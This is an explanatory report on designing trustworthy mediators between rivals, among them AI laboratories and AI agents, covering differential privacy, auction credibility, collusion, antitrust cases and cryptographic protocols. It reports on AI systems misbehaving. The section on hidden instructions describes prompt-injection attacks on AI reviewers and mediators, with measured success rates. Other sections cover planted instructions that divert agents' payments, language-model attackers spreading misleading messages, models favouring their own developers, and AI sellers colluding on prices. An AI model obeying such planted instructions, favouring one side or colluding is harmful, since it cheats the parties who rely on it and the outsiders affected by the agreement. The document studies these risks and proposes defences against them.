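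The method comes from differential privacy, a mathematical standard for protecting individuals' data. A procedure meets this standard if changing one person's data barely changes the probability of any result. More precisely, if a result has probability P with the original data and Q after one person's data has changed, then P must be at most e^ε × Q + δ, where ε and δ are small numbers. This must hold for every possible result and every possible change. If ε is 0.05 and δ is negligible, changing one person's data can't make any result more than about 5 per cent more likely.

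A mediator cannot fully meet this standard, because its advice to a driver has to depend on where that driver is going. The paper therefore introduces joint differential privacy, which applies the same test only to the advice the other drivers receive.

The argument that lying gains little has three steps. Suppose no party can get a payoff above U.

1. The mediator computes advice that is close to a Nash equilibrium. If everyone else follows it, no party can gain more than a small amount, η, by doing something different.
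2. A party that lies may receive different advice, but this is no help in itself, since it could have taken any action anyway. It can benefit only by changing what the others do. Because the lie barely changes their advice, this is worth at most U(ε + δ).
3. With some small probability β, the computation fails to find a near-equilibrium. This adds at most Uβ.

A party can therefore gain at most η + U(ε + δ + β) by lying, ignoring the advice or both. If U = 1, η = 0.02, ε = 0.05 and δ + β = 0.01, the most it can gain is 0.08.

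To find suitable advice, the mediator simulates drivers who take turns switching to their best route. The simulated drivers see only a slightly randomised count of the cars on each road, with errors large enough to hide any one driver's report but small compared with the total traffic. This works for games where parties share facilities and care about how crowded each one is, as haulage firms do with loading docks. For large games in general, the paper's result requires a mediator that can verify reports.

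The method needs many parties because the limit on what a party can gain by lying shrinks slowly, roughly in proportion to one over the fourth root of the number of parties. Halving the limit takes 16 times as many parties. Ignoring constants and some slowly growing factors, the limit is 0.1 for 10,000 parties and 0.84 for two. Since the highest payoff is 1, the limit for two parties rules out very little.

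With two rivals, the mediator's advice to one usually has to depend heavily on what the other reports. Under the rule for strong and weak parties, a weak party is never told to accept 0.3 if its rival reports weakness, but is told to accept it with probability 5/8 if the rival reports strength. The rule would therefore need a δ of at least 5/8, which would make the guarantee worthless. A mediator that ignored each laboratory's report when advising the other would be hard to manipulate, but it could do little to coordinate them.

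### Hostile traders in a simulated market

Some parties may want to damage the market itself. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, by Eugene Ng Yi Sheng and Bingquan Shen, tested how well a mediator protects honest traders from such parties. Eighteen agents, all running the language model DeepSeek-V3, each produced one of three goods and benefited only from consuming the other two. They bartered for 200 rounds, and a trader could take its partner's goods without handing over its own.

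The researchers compared eight arrangements, all of which let the agents talk to one another. After 50 rounds they added four hostile agents, simple programs that always cheated when they could. They raised the number to eight after round 100 and 16 after round 150. The table shows the average honest agent's gains.

| Arrangement | Rounds 1–50 | Rounds 151–200 | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
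| Mediation | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Freedom to change trading partners | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Regulator that fines and suspends | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| Communication only | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Complaints to an adjudicator | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Paying to punish others | 189 | 160 | 685 |

Honest agents gained 29 per cent more with mediation than with communication alone. Contracts did poorly here, although they were the most successful mechanism in CoopEval. Many agents rejected proposed contracts or let them expire, and agents completed less than a third as many trades with contracts as with the mediator.

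Ng and Shen then replaced the simple hostile agents with language models and refined their instructions over six versions. The strongest attack combined bait offers with misleading private messages, which mixed true facts about past trades with uncheckable accusations about motives. The attack cut honest agents' gains by 13.3 per cent, to 1,350, mainly by making them distrust one another. In rounds 51 to 100, trades between honest agents fell by 28.5 per cent. Honest agents that still chose to trade could do so safely through the mediator, which kept the market from collapsing.

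The researchers ran each condition only once, so nobody knows how much of any difference is due to chance. The first version of the attack raised honest agents' gains by 14 per cent. Ng and Shen suggest that the clumsy attackers served as extra trading partners, but the rise could also be random variation, which would then be as large as the damage from the strongest attack. The large gap between mediation and communication alone is more convincing than the exact ranking of the arrangements or the figure of 13.3 per cent.

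The attackers also could not persuade the mediator, because it was ordinary software that applied a fixed rule to structured choices. A hostile party has more ways to manipulate a mediator that reads documents and messages.

### Instructions hidden in submissions

A language model receives both its instructions and the material it has to judge as text, and can confuse the two. A party could exploit this by hiding an instruction to the mediator in a draft contract or a piece of evidence. The best measurements of this kind of attack come from academic peer review, where some authors have hidden instructions in their papers, hoping an AI reviewer would follow them.

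Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, gave 898 papers to 12 language models, with and without a hidden request for a positive review. Among papers that had originally scored below 8 out of 10, the hidden request raised about 70 per cent to 8 or higher with Gemini 3 Flash, but fewer than 2 per cent with GPT-5.4. An earlier test, *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025), found that a similar request raised the average score of 1,441 papers by only about 0.35 points. That average includes papers that already had high scores and little room to rise, so the two results are closer than they look.

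A mediator's designer can start by choosing a model that resists such instructions, but even a 2 per cent failure rate matters if a party can keep submitting documents. If the mediator only needs to read and compare documents, the designer can also deny it access to software tools. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) found that models without tools followed invisible instructions in at most 16.9 per cent of cases, and that the rate rose sharply for every model once it could use tools.

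Structured inputs reduce the risk further. *DRAssist* (2025), a system that uses language models to help resolve insurance and domain-name disputes, first puts each dispute into a standard form. A mediator between purchasing agents could accept only a price, a quantity and a delivery date, leaving no room for a hidden instruction. If the parties must submit longer documents, one model can extract the relevant facts and a short program can apply a fixed rule to them. A hidden instruction might still corrupt the extracted facts, but it could not make the program break its rule. A second model or a human auditor could check the facts against the documents.

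These defences are plausible, but Li and colleagues did not test any of them in their peer-review experiment, and DRAssist was not designed as a security measure. Penalties may also help. ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, now treats hidden instructions to AI reviewers as research misconduct. Parties to a mediation could agree in advance that anyone caught hiding instructions loses the disputed point.

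### Framing, order and salesmanship

A party can also influence a language model with text that anyone can see. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) gave models conflicting instructions of equal authority and measured how much the framing of those instructions changed the models' answers. On a scale from 0 (identical patterns of answers) to 1 (completely different patterns), changing the framing moved the answers by 0.283 on average, while rewording the same framing moved them by 0.032. A laboratory might get a different ruling by calling a new training run "maintenance" rather than "an upgrade".

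*Framing Matters* (2026) reports that the usual remedies, such as telling a model to ignore the framing or to reason step by step, only partly work. Removing the framing before the model sees the case is probably safer. The mediator could ask both laboratories for the same figures on computing power and training time, and the run could count as breaking the agreement if those figures exceeded a fixed threshold.

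The order of submissions had only a small effect in *Silent Arbitration*, but a very large one in *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market in which AI assistants bought from AI sellers. The assistants chose the first proposal they received 60 to 100 per cent of the time and almost never chose the third, apparently because proposals arrived one after another and the assistants accepted the first adequate one. When three identical businesses appeared together in a list, the leading models chose each about equally often. A mediator can therefore avoid most of this problem by collecting every submission before it considers any. It can also judge the case once in each order and refer it to a person if the results differ.

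*Magentic Marketplace* also let sellers use fake credentials, invented popularity and planted instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these tricks. GPT-4o and some smaller models did not, and planted instructions often diverted all their payments to the dishonest seller. Newer models may resist the same tricks better, but parties will also use newer models to devise new ones. A mediator depends less on the model's judgement if it gives weight only to credentials it can check with the issuer.

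### False identities

One party can pretend to be many. Suppose a mediator sets a fixed price at the median of the costs that five suppliers report. Honest reports of 50, 55, 60, 65 and 70 give a price of 60. If one supplier also registers four fake companies that each report 90, the price rises to 70. With six, it rises to 90. Structured inputs and a fixed rule do not prevent this, because every report is in the right form and the program applies its rule correctly.

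False identities also weaken the protection of differential privacy, which limits the influence of each individual report. If ε is 0.05, one report can make a result about 5 per cent more likely, but 50 reports from the same party could make it about 12 times as likely.

No published study appears to have measured how well a language-model mediator works when one party uses many false identities. The closest evidence is the market simulation, where 16 of the 34 agents were hostile by the end and honest agents still did well with the mediator. But the traders voted on the mediator's rule at the start, before any hostile agents arrived. A party with enough false identities at that point could have chosen the rule.

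A mediator can make it harder for one party to pose as several by requiring a deposit for each participant, checking company registers and counting all companies under the same owner as one. A leading AI laboratory could hardly pretend to be several laboratories, but it could encourage friendly smaller firms to join an agreement and vote with it. Requiring the consent of every major laboratory would prevent those extra votes from deciding anything.

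## When a mediator colludes with one party, or with all of them against outsiders

A mediator that the parties cannot manipulate may still secretly favour one of them or cheat them all for its own profit. Kydd argued that openly known bias can make a mediator more believable, but a party cannot allow for bias it doesn't know about. A mediator may also serve all the parties faithfully and help them profit at outsiders' expense.

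### Lies that no single party can detect

In a second-price auction, each bidder submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose the bids are 100 and 60. The winner should pay 60, but the auctioneer tells it that the other bid was 99 and charges 99. The winner cannot tell this is false, because a rival could have bid 99. The loser learns only that it lost. The two bidders could discover the lie by comparing their bids.

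Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, call a departure from the announced rules safe if it always leaves every party with an innocent explanation, meaning that the party could have seen the same thing under the rules if the other parties' private information had been different. A mechanism is credible if the auctioneer cannot gain on average from any safe departure. The definition applies to any mediator that runs a mechanism through private messages.

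An auctioneer in Connecticut admitted charging a trusting elderly customer his full mailed bid on every lot, even when it was considerably higher than the second-highest bid. A middleman who passes a seller's price on to a buyer for a 10 per cent commission can also cheat by quoting the buyer a higher price and keeping the difference. If a supplier's agent asks for 75, for example, a mediator could tell the buyer's agent 85 and keep the extra 10. The parties could prevent this by both signing a contract that states the price.

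Akbarpour and Li proved that three desirable properties cannot all hold in an auction that earns the seller the highest possible average revenue. Their result assumes that only the winner pays and that the bidders' values are independent and come from the same well-behaved distribution. Each standard auction has two of the properties:

| Auction | Each bidder acts once, without seeing other bids | Honest bidding is best whatever others do | Auctioneer gains nothing from safe cheating |
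|---|---|---|---|
| First-price: the winner pays its own bid | Yes | No | Yes |
| Second-price: the winner pays the second-highest bid | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ascending: the price rises until one bidder is left | No | Yes | Yes |

In a first-price auction, the winner knows exactly what it should pay, so the auctioneer cannot inflate the price. But bidders have to guess how far below their true values they can safely bid.

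The ascending auction is credible even if the auctioneer speaks to each bidder privately by telephone. Suppose each bidder's value is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, which makes 50 the seller's best minimum price. One bidder drops out at 60, and an honest auctioneer sells to the other at that price. A dishonest one could pretend that the rival was still bidding and raise the price to 70. But it knows only that the remaining bidder's value is between 60 and 100, so this bidder has a one in four chance of quitting before 70, and average revenue would fall from 60 to 52.5. In the sealed auction, the auctioneer could safely charge 99 because it had already seen the bid of 100.

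This is a problem for the revelation principle, which assumes that the mediator will follow its rule. Akbarpour and Li point out that if the mediator is not bound by its rule, asking each party for all its private information at the start lets it learn exactly how far it can exploit each one. A mediator that asks a series of narrow questions may be slower, but it has fewer opportunities to cheat.

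Even a first-price auction may not be credible if the seller has private information. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (2025) shows that bidders who are unsure of the minimum price cannot tell whether the seller set it in advance or adjusted it during the auction. The seller can therefore act on what it learns while each bidder sees what looks like an ordinary sealed auction.

### Secret favour in a peace settlement

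The impossibility result concerns auctions, but safe departures are also possible in other kinds of mediation. Hörner and colleagues designed a rule for two rivals of unknown strength, under which the mediator should recommend a 0.7 to 0.3 split to an unequal pair with probability 5/8, and otherwise an equal split.

A mediator that secretly favours B could choose whichever of these recommendations is better for B. It would always recommend 0.7 for B when B is strong and A is weak, and an equal split when B is weak and A is strong. Every recommendation A receives is one the rule could have produced. If A trusts the mediator and accepts, the probability of peace stays at 7/8, so measuring only how often the parties settle would not reveal the bias. But A's average payoff is 0.05 lower and B's is 0.05 higher.

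A might become suspicious after many disputes. Under the honest rule, a strong party should receive a recommendation of 0.7 in 5 of 16 disputes on average, so the chance of receiving none in ten disputes is only about 2 per cent. But two states on the brink of war, or two laboratories negotiating a slowdown, will rarely have ten comparable disputes to examine. A firm with thousands of suppliers might, but each supplier would see only its own few cases.

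### Paying a mediator to hide evidence

Economists have also studied how a party might pay a supervisor to hide evidence. In Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986), an owner hires a supervisor to observe a worker. The supervisor sometimes finds proof that the job was easier than the worker claimed. The supervisor can hide this proof but not forge it, and the worker is willing to pay to keep it hidden.

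Suppose two laboratories, A and B, hire a mediator to inspect their compliance with a slowdown. The mediator finds proof that A has broken the agreement, and hiding it is worth 10 to A. A bribe loses some of its value because it has to stay secret. If it loses half, A would pay at most 10, which would be worth 5 to the mediator. A contract that pays the mediator more than 5 for producing proof will therefore defeat the bribe. If more frequent inspections cut A's gain from a hidden breach to 4, a reward just above 2 would be enough.

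This works under several conditions:

- The mediator must be unable to forge evidence, or it could accuse an honest laboratory to collect the reward.
- The parties must know roughly how much a breach is worth, so that they can set the reward high enough.
- The reward must come from money that the guilty party cannot withhold, such as a deposit that both laboratories pay in advance.

A large customer can also influence a mediator without paying an explicit bribe. If a buyer brings a mediator a thousand disputes a year and each supplier brings one, the mediator has reason to please the buyer. A reward for proof in one dispute would have to be worth more than all that future business.

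Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort's *Separation of Regulators against Collusive Behavior* (1999) showed that dividing a regulator's powers between two bodies can make such collusion harder, because each has less discretion to use in return for a bribe. For the laboratories, one mediator could inspect computing records while another interviewed staff, with neither knowing what the other had found. A laboratory that bribed one could not be sure that the other had no proof. This protection disappears if the two mediators share information or answer to the same owner.

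Their earlier paper, *Collusion under Asymmetric Information* (1997), deals with colluders that hide information from one another. A side deal between them is a negotiation between parties with private information, and it can fail for the same reasons as any other such negotiation. For example, a mediator might demand too much for its silence because it overestimates what the breach is worth.

The company that operates an AI mediator has financial interests, even if the mediator has no use for money. The contract therefore has to account for them, including what the company earns from each party in its other business.

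### Google's advertising auctions

Google's advertising business is an example of an intermediary with interests on several sides of a transaction. When someone opens a web page, an auction often decides which advertisement appears. Google provides DFP, the software publishers use to offer the space; AdX, the exchange that runs the auction; and a popular tool advertisers use to bid, which court documents call AdWords. Google earns money from both publishers, who want a high price, and advertisers, who want a low one.

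Texas and other states have accused Google of a practice that closely resembles the false second bid. In a lawsuit that began in 2020, they alleged that Google ran a secret programme called Project Bernanke. Google had told publishers that its exchange used second-price auctions. According to the states, Google sometimes charged the winning advertiser the second-highest bid but paid the publisher on the basis of the third. If the bids were 10, 8 and 5, the advertiser would pay 8 and the publisher would receive 5, before fees. The states alleged that Google used the difference to raise its advertisers' bids in other auctions they would otherwise have lost. Google has denied wrongdoing.

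The main court findings come from a separate case that the Justice Department and a group of states brought in Virginia. In April 2025, Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google had illegally monopolised the markets for publishers' software and advertising exchanges, and had unlawfully tied DFP to AdX. She rejected the claim that Google had also monopolised a market for advertisers' networks. According to *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026), the court also found that Google had created dozens of policies that disadvantaged competitors and manipulated auctions in its own favour.

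One of these policies, "Last Look", let Google's exchange see the best price from rival exchanges before deciding whether to beat it. If a rival had offered 5 and an advertiser on Google's exchange would pay 7, the exchange could win with a bid just above 5. A mediator that shows one party the other's sealed offer gives that party the same kind of advantage. The finding of unlawful tying does not establish that Google reported false second bids, which would be a different kind of misconduct.

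In September 2026, the judge ordered Google to change its advertising system but did not order a breakup, ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026) reported. DFP must work with rival exchanges as it does with AdX, and the court restricted Google's ability to favour itself when bidding. The Department of Justice (2026) says Google also agreed to disclose how its "black-box" auctions work. A monitor and a technical committee will oversee compliance. The order lasts six years, although the government asked for fifteen.

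Google is appealing the case, and publishers including Gannett and the Daily Mail have urged a federal judge in New York not to let the appeal delay a trial of their own claims, according to Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'*.

The dispute over remedies was partly about whether rules can control an intermediary that keeps its conflict of interest. The government wanted Google to sell AdX and DFP, which would have reduced that conflict. The judge thought a sale would be too complex and rules on data sharing and access could serve the same purpose. Montoya objects that Google repeatedly replaced policies customers complained about with others that also favoured itself. If that pattern continues, the monitor will have to catch practices that nobody anticipated when the court wrote the order. The parties to an AI mediation face the same choice between removing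 a mediator's conflict of interest and trying to police its effects.

### A mediator that is close to one side

A party's software vendor might build or host the mediator. The vendor could then see both sides' confidential messages and change the mediator's instructions. Suppose a supplier's agent privately tells the mediator that its cost is 60, and the company hosting the mediator passes this on to the buyer. The buyer then offers 62. The supplier cannot tell whether the mediator leaked the figure or the buyer was just bargaining hard, so the leak is a safe departure in Akbarpour and Li's sense.

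A model may also favour its developer without anyone asking it to. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) reports on about 20,000 queries to four widely used models. In word-association tasks, the models overwhelmingly paired positive words with their own names, companies and chief executives rather than with those of competitors. The preference disappeared when the researchers queried the models through developer interfaces, where the models often did not recognise who they were. When the researchers assigned a model a different identity, its preference followed that identity.

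This suggests that, as a simple precaution, the designer of a mediator between AI laboratories could withhold the mediator's identity and replace the laboratories' names with neutral labels. But a description of a training run might still reveal which laboratory ran it, and a developer could deliberately train its model to favour it in response to subtler clues than a name.

Some models prefer text written by AI systems. *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) had language models choose between pairs of products, one described by a person and the other by a model. When GPT-4 wrote the AI descriptions, the models chose the product with the AI description 89 per cent of the time. Human judges did so only 36 per cent of the time, so better writing does not seem to explain the difference. The models are now old, and there were few human judges. If the effect persists in mediators,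 a small supplier that writes its own submissions would be at a disadvantage against a buyer that uses an AI agent. The supplier could respond by using an AI agent too, or the mediator could restrict both sides to structured inputs.

The parties might also all use the same model as the mediator, and would then be likely to share its mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. In one set of test results, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. On a question with three wrong answers, random errors would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies.

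If the mediator misread a contract, both parties' agents might misread it in the same way, and nobody would object. Two models that each misread 5 per cent of contracts would both misread only 0.25 per cent if their errors were independent. If the second model repeated half of the first one's errors, both would misread 2.5 per cent. A pair of mediators, one chosen by each side, offers less protection if both run on the same model.

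These experiments show that a mediator can have a bias its operator never intended. A contract that removes the operator's reason to cheat would not correct that bias. The experiments measured preferences and errors in other tasks, so they don't show how often an AI mediator would favour a party.

### When bidders use a mediator against the seller

A mediator can also be completely loyal to the parties and still harm an outsider. In the auction with bids of 100 and 60, suppose both bidders delegate to a mediator that submits only the higher bid. If there is no minimum price, the winner pays the seller nothing instead of 60.

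The mediator must still find out which bidder values the item more. If the winner paid nothing, both would exaggerate how much they value it. *Collusive Bidder Behavior at Single-Object Second-Price and English Auctions* (Graham and Marshall, 1987) describes a solution in which the bidders hold a second-price auction among themselves, and the winner pays the second-highest bid to the group's organiser instead of the seller. The organiser gives every member an equal payment, fixed in advance from the average amount it expects to collect. Since no member can increase the payment it receives by lying, honest bidding remains best. The bidders have good reason to trust such a mediator, but the seller receives less money.

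Mediators in auctions are not always so harmful. *Mediators in position auctions* (Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2009) extends the theory of mediators that act for the parties to situations with private information. It applies the theory to auctions in which advertisers compete for places on a web page, with higher places getting more clicks.

Ashlagi and colleagues wanted to achieve the result of a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction, in which each winner pays the amount that its presence costs the other bidders. They wanted this result because it gives the places to the advertisers that value them most and makes honest bidding the best strategy whatever others do. Websites generally used other rules, but the mediator can produce the VCG result without changing the website's auction.

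Suppose the top place gets 100 clicks and the second gets 50. Advertisers A, B and C value each click at 10, 8 and 4. The website gives the places to the two highest bidders and charges each the next-highest bid per click. Because A takes part, B gets the second place instead of the top one and loses 400, while C gets no place and loses 200. A's VCG price is therefore 600, or 6 per click. Because B takes part, C loses 200, so B's VCG price is 200, or 4 per click.

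If all three delegate and report their values, the mediator bids 10 for A, 6 for B and 4 for C. The website's rule then charges A 6 per click and B 4. If one advertiser stays out, the mediator bids the full values of the other two. A gains 400 by delegating, but at most 300 by bidding directly, which it gets by taking second place. B gains 200 and C gains nothing either way. No single advertiser can gain more by bidding directly, so this is a mediated equilibrium.

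With the mediator, the website receives 800. Without it, the website receives 900 in one equilibrium, where B bids 7 and A pays 7 per click, and less than 800 in others, where B bids less than 6. The mediator might therefore harm the website or help it, depending on how the advertisers would otherwise have bid. The advertisers could also ask a mediator to lower prices as far as possible, and the website could not tell which kind of mediator they had chosen just because they were all willing to delegate.

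In CoopEval's experiments with AI agents, mediation helped the sellers in the traveller's dilemma by stopping them from undercutting each other. The game has no customers, but in a real market the same cooperation could raise the prices customers pay.

### RealPage and rents

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In lawsuits, renters and public authorities accused landlords of using it to coordinate prices. They alleged that RealPage collected private information from competitors and gave each one private advice, which would make it a mediator in the sense used here. A landlord that raises its rent alone may lose tenants to cheaper buildings, but that risk is smaller if it expects its competitors to receive and follow similar advice. Landlords can coordinate this way without speaking to one another.

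Higher rents alone do not prove coordination. Calder-Wang and Kim (2024) found in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* that buildings using such software raised rents more in good times but cut them more in bad times, as better information about demand would lead them to do. They also found evidence that rents were higher where more buildings used the software, which is harder to explain by efficiency alone.

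A federal court has approved settlements worth nearly $360 million for renters, according to Strupp's *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (2026). The settlements cover people who rented from landlords that used RealPage's software between October 2018 and November 2025. The defendants also agreed to change their business practices, according to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. The defendants deny wrongdoing, and the settlements do not establish whether they broke the law. A legal expert told Strupp that the outcome did not necessarily settle the issue of algorithmic pricing.

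Public authorities have also reached deals. A subsidiary of the investment firm Blackstone agreed to pay nine states $7 million (Law360, *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*), and the District of Columbia settled with two landlords for $9.3 million (Law360, *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case*).

The settlement that the Justice Department proposed with RealPage in November 2025 would bar the company's software from using competitors' current private data to set rents. Any private data used to train its models would have to be at least a year old. Landlords could still get advice, but it would depend less on what their competitors were doing at the time. Such a rule would make a mediator much less useful for helping rivals coordinate, which is the aim when the coordination itself is the harm.

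### Protecting people outside the agreement

Telling AI agents not to collude may achieve little. *Institutional AI* (2026) tested this in simulated markets where language models acting as competing sellers decided how much to produce. Some sellers had no special rules, some had a written instruction not to collude, and some operated under public rules that software enforced. The software looked for evidence of coordination, imposed penalties and kept a log. Severe collusion occurred in 50 per cent of the 90 runs without special rules and in 5.6 per cent of the 90 runs with enforcement. The written instruction brought no reliable improvement.

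The result supports penalties over appeals to good behaviour, at least for sellers that respond to profit. It is less informative about a mediator that helps sellers conceal their coordination. The enforcement software could observe the whole simulated market, while a competition authority might see only prices, which can also rise together when costs increase.

The four conditions for trusting a mediator all concern the parties. A cartel's mediator could be well informed, bound to its rule, open with the cartel's members about its interests and easy for them to check. Meeting each condition would make it better at keeping prices high. Showing that the parties can trust a mediator therefore doesn't show that the public can.

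A single agreement among the AI laboratories could both help and harm outsiders. A joint slowdown might protect the public by leaving more time for safety work, but the same mediator could help the laboratories keep prices up, shut out smaller developers or keep quiet about an accident. Outsiders would need to know which actions the mediator coordinates and how these affect people who have not signed, while the laboratories need confidence that it will not reveal their trade secrets. One way to meet both needs would be to publish the mediator's rule and give a regulator access to its records, but keep each laboratory's technical details from its rivals. The regulator could then object to a clause on prices without disturbing the rest of the agreement.

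## Replacing the mediator with a cryptographic protocol

Rivals that cannot find a mediator they trust may be able to carry out an agreed calculation on everyone's private information themselves, using a technique called secure multi-party computation. They exchange messages until each party has its own result. No party learns more about the others' information than it can work out from that result.

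For example, three laboratories might want to know how much computing power they use in total without any of them disclosing its own figure. Each splits its figure into three random numbers that add up to it, keeps one and sends one to each of the others. A laboratory that uses 40 might choose 512, −130 and −342. Each laboratory then adds up the three numbers it holds and announces the sum. The three sums add up to the total, but no laboratory has seen enough to work out another's figure. Parties can carry out longer calculations in a similar way, step by step, with each holding only a piece of every intermediate result.

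A protocol's result can still reveal a secret. If the protocol sets the price of a shipment halfway between the supplier's cost of 60 and the buyer's value of 100, the supplier can infer the buyer's value from the price of 80. A mediator that announced the price would reveal just as much.

### Drawing private advice in the game of chicken

*A Cryptographic Solution to a Game Theoretic Problem* (Dodis, Halevi and Rabin, 2000) showed how two parties can replace a mediator that gives private advice. In the game of chicken described earlier, the mediator picked one of three pairs of recommendations at random: both laboratories slow down, only A races, or only B races. Each laboratory averaged 5. Imre Bárány had proved that talking lets two parties with unlimited computing power reach only averages of Nash equilibria, which here means at most 4.67 each if both do equally well. Encryption that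 neither party can break in practice removes this limit.

The basic protocol has four steps:

1. A shuffles the three pairs, encrypts both halves of each pair so that only A can decrypt them, and sends the list to B.
2. B picks a pair at random. It disguises A's half by changing the encryption but not the content, and adds a secret random number to its own half, which this kind of encryption allows without decrypting anything. It sends both halves back.
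3. A decrypts its own half and reads its recommendation. It also decrypts B's half, but sees only B's recommendation plus the secret number, and sends this sum to B.
4. B subtracts the secret number and reads its recommendation.

If 1 stands for "race", 0 stands for "slow down" and B's secret number is 57, advice for B to race reaches A as 58. A can't tell whether that is 1 plus 57 or 0 plus 58. A doesn't know which pair B picked, and B couldn't read the pairs when it chose. A laboratory that draws "slow down" is therefore as unsure about the other's advice as it would be with a mediator. The parties can make a pair more likely by listing it more than once. Listing mutual slowing twice and each of the other pairs once produces the advice with an average payoff of 5.25.

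A could cheat by filling the list with pairs in which it races. Each party therefore provides a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the party followed the rules but doesn't reveal its secret choices. The improved protocol takes only five messages.

### Quitting after a bad draw

A learns its recommendation before B does. If that recommendation is "slow down", A could stop the protocol so that B never receives any advice. Cryptography lets B detect this, but A can still choose any move afterwards. Dodis and colleagues therefore have each party respond to quitting by playing the strategy that makes the quitter's best possible payoff as low as possible. In chicken, B does this by racing. A then gets at most 2, whereas following the advice to slow down gives it 4 on average.

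In other games, the punishment may also hurt the party that carries it out. *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* (2023) gives the extreme example of someone who threatens to destroy the world unless she gets a dollar. Paying her is a Nash equilibrium, but she probably wouldn't carry out the threat. Dodis and colleagues acknowledged that their own punishment could be an "empty threat".

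In *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols* (2010), Gradwohl, Livne and Rosen proposed punishing a quitter by playing the Nash equilibrium that is worst for it. This threat is credible because no party can gain by departing alone from a Nash equilibrium. In chicken, the worst equilibrium for A has A slowing down and B racing. It gives B 7, so B would gladly carry out the punishment. But their proof covers only advice that amounts to a lottery between Nash equilibria, so it doesn't cover the advice worth 5.

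In *Limits on the Power of Cryptographic Cheap Talk*, Hubáček, Nielsen and Rosen showed that, in general, two parties can replace the mediator without empty threats only if every recommendation gives the party that receives it at least as much as that party's worst Nash equilibrium. The advice in chicken meets this condition, but they constructed games where some of the most attractive advice does not. For example, a game's only Nash equilibrium might give each party 5, while the advice is worth 6 on average but includes one recommendation worth 4. A party that receives this recommendation would rather quit and get 5.

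Letting that party learn its recommendation last does not help, because it can wait until both parties have their recommendations and then send the other its complete record of the protocol. Once the other party knows its recommendation, the two have no stable way to play that gives it less than its worst Nash equilibrium would.

Hörner and colleagues' rule for peace talks, which sometimes makes talks between two strong parties fail, has a related weakness. If the parties ran it themselves, both would learn from a breakdown that their rival was strong, and they could start again and settle. The risk of a breakdown would then no longer deter weak parties from claiming to be strong. A mediator can at least refuse to resume the talks after a breakdown.

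### Hiding which round matters

Sometimes two parties want to learn an answer rather than coordinate their moves. At the end of the calculation, each holds one piece of the answer and needs the other's to read it. Each might want to receive the other's piece without sending its own.

*Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2006) solves this by having the parties exchange pieces over several rounds, most of which are dummies. In each round, the pieces are real with probability α, and nobody can tell whether they are real until the pieces are put together. If a party withholds its piece in a dummy round, the other stops and neither learns the answer.

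Suppose the answer is worth 3 to a party if both learn it, 10 if only that party learns it, and nothing if neither does. If α is 1/4, withholding is worth 2.5 on average, less than the 3 the party gets by continuing, and the exchange takes four rounds on average. In this example α can be at most 0.3. The more a party would gain from learning the answer alone, the lower α must be and the longer the exchange takes.

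### How many parties it takes

A group can replace a mediator more easily if only a few of its members are likely to cheat. Abraham and colleagues assume that up to k parties may collude to raise their own payoffs, and that up to t others may do anything, because they are faulty, malicious or want something nobody anticipated. The protocol must ensure that colluding gains nothing and that the unpredictable parties cannot harm the rest.

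*Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (Abraham, Dolev and Halpern, 2007) sets out how many parties are needed to replace the mediator under different assumptions. The last two columns give the minimum number of parties when there is one potential cheat, and when there is one potential cheat and one unpredictable party.

| Number of parties | Assumptions | k = 1, t = 0 | k = 1, t = 1 |
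|---|---|---|---|
| More than 3k + 3t | No cryptography, punishment or knowledge of payoffs | 4 | 7 |
| More than 2k + 3t | Known payoffs, and a punishment that leaves everyone worse off than the mediator's equilibrium | 3 | 6 |
| More than 2k + 2t | A way to broadcast to everyone | 3 | 5 |
| More than k + 3t | Cryptography | 2 | 5 |
| More than k + t | Cryptography and a trusted directory of the parties' encryption keys | 2 | 3 |

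All five results assume that the parties can exchange private messages that arrive on time. The last three also allow a party a very small gain from cheating. Under the same assumptions, a group smaller than the threshold cannot replace every mediator, although it may still be able to replace some.

The four biggest AI laboratories could therefore do without cryptography if no two of them colluded and all of them were predictable. If two might collude, they would need cryptography. If one might cheat and another might act unpredictably, they would also need the trusted directory, which would shift some of their trust from the mediator to whoever ran the directory. Abraham and colleagues think parties may still find this easier to accept than an intermediary. False identities could also make these counts wrong, since a laboratory that secretly controlled two participants would count as two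 colluders.

Two rivals can enlarge the group by recruiting outsiders. In a protocol by Bárány, only two participants make decisions, and the others help them hide information from each other. A larger group also avoids the problem of empty threats. According to *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators*, more than 3k parties can replace a mediator so that no group of k expects to gain by deviating, even after something has gone wrong. Two laboratories and two outsiders would be enough if no two of the four colluded. If an outsider might collude with a laboratory, the laboratories would need seven participants in total, including themselves. This result does not allow for parties that behave unpredictably.

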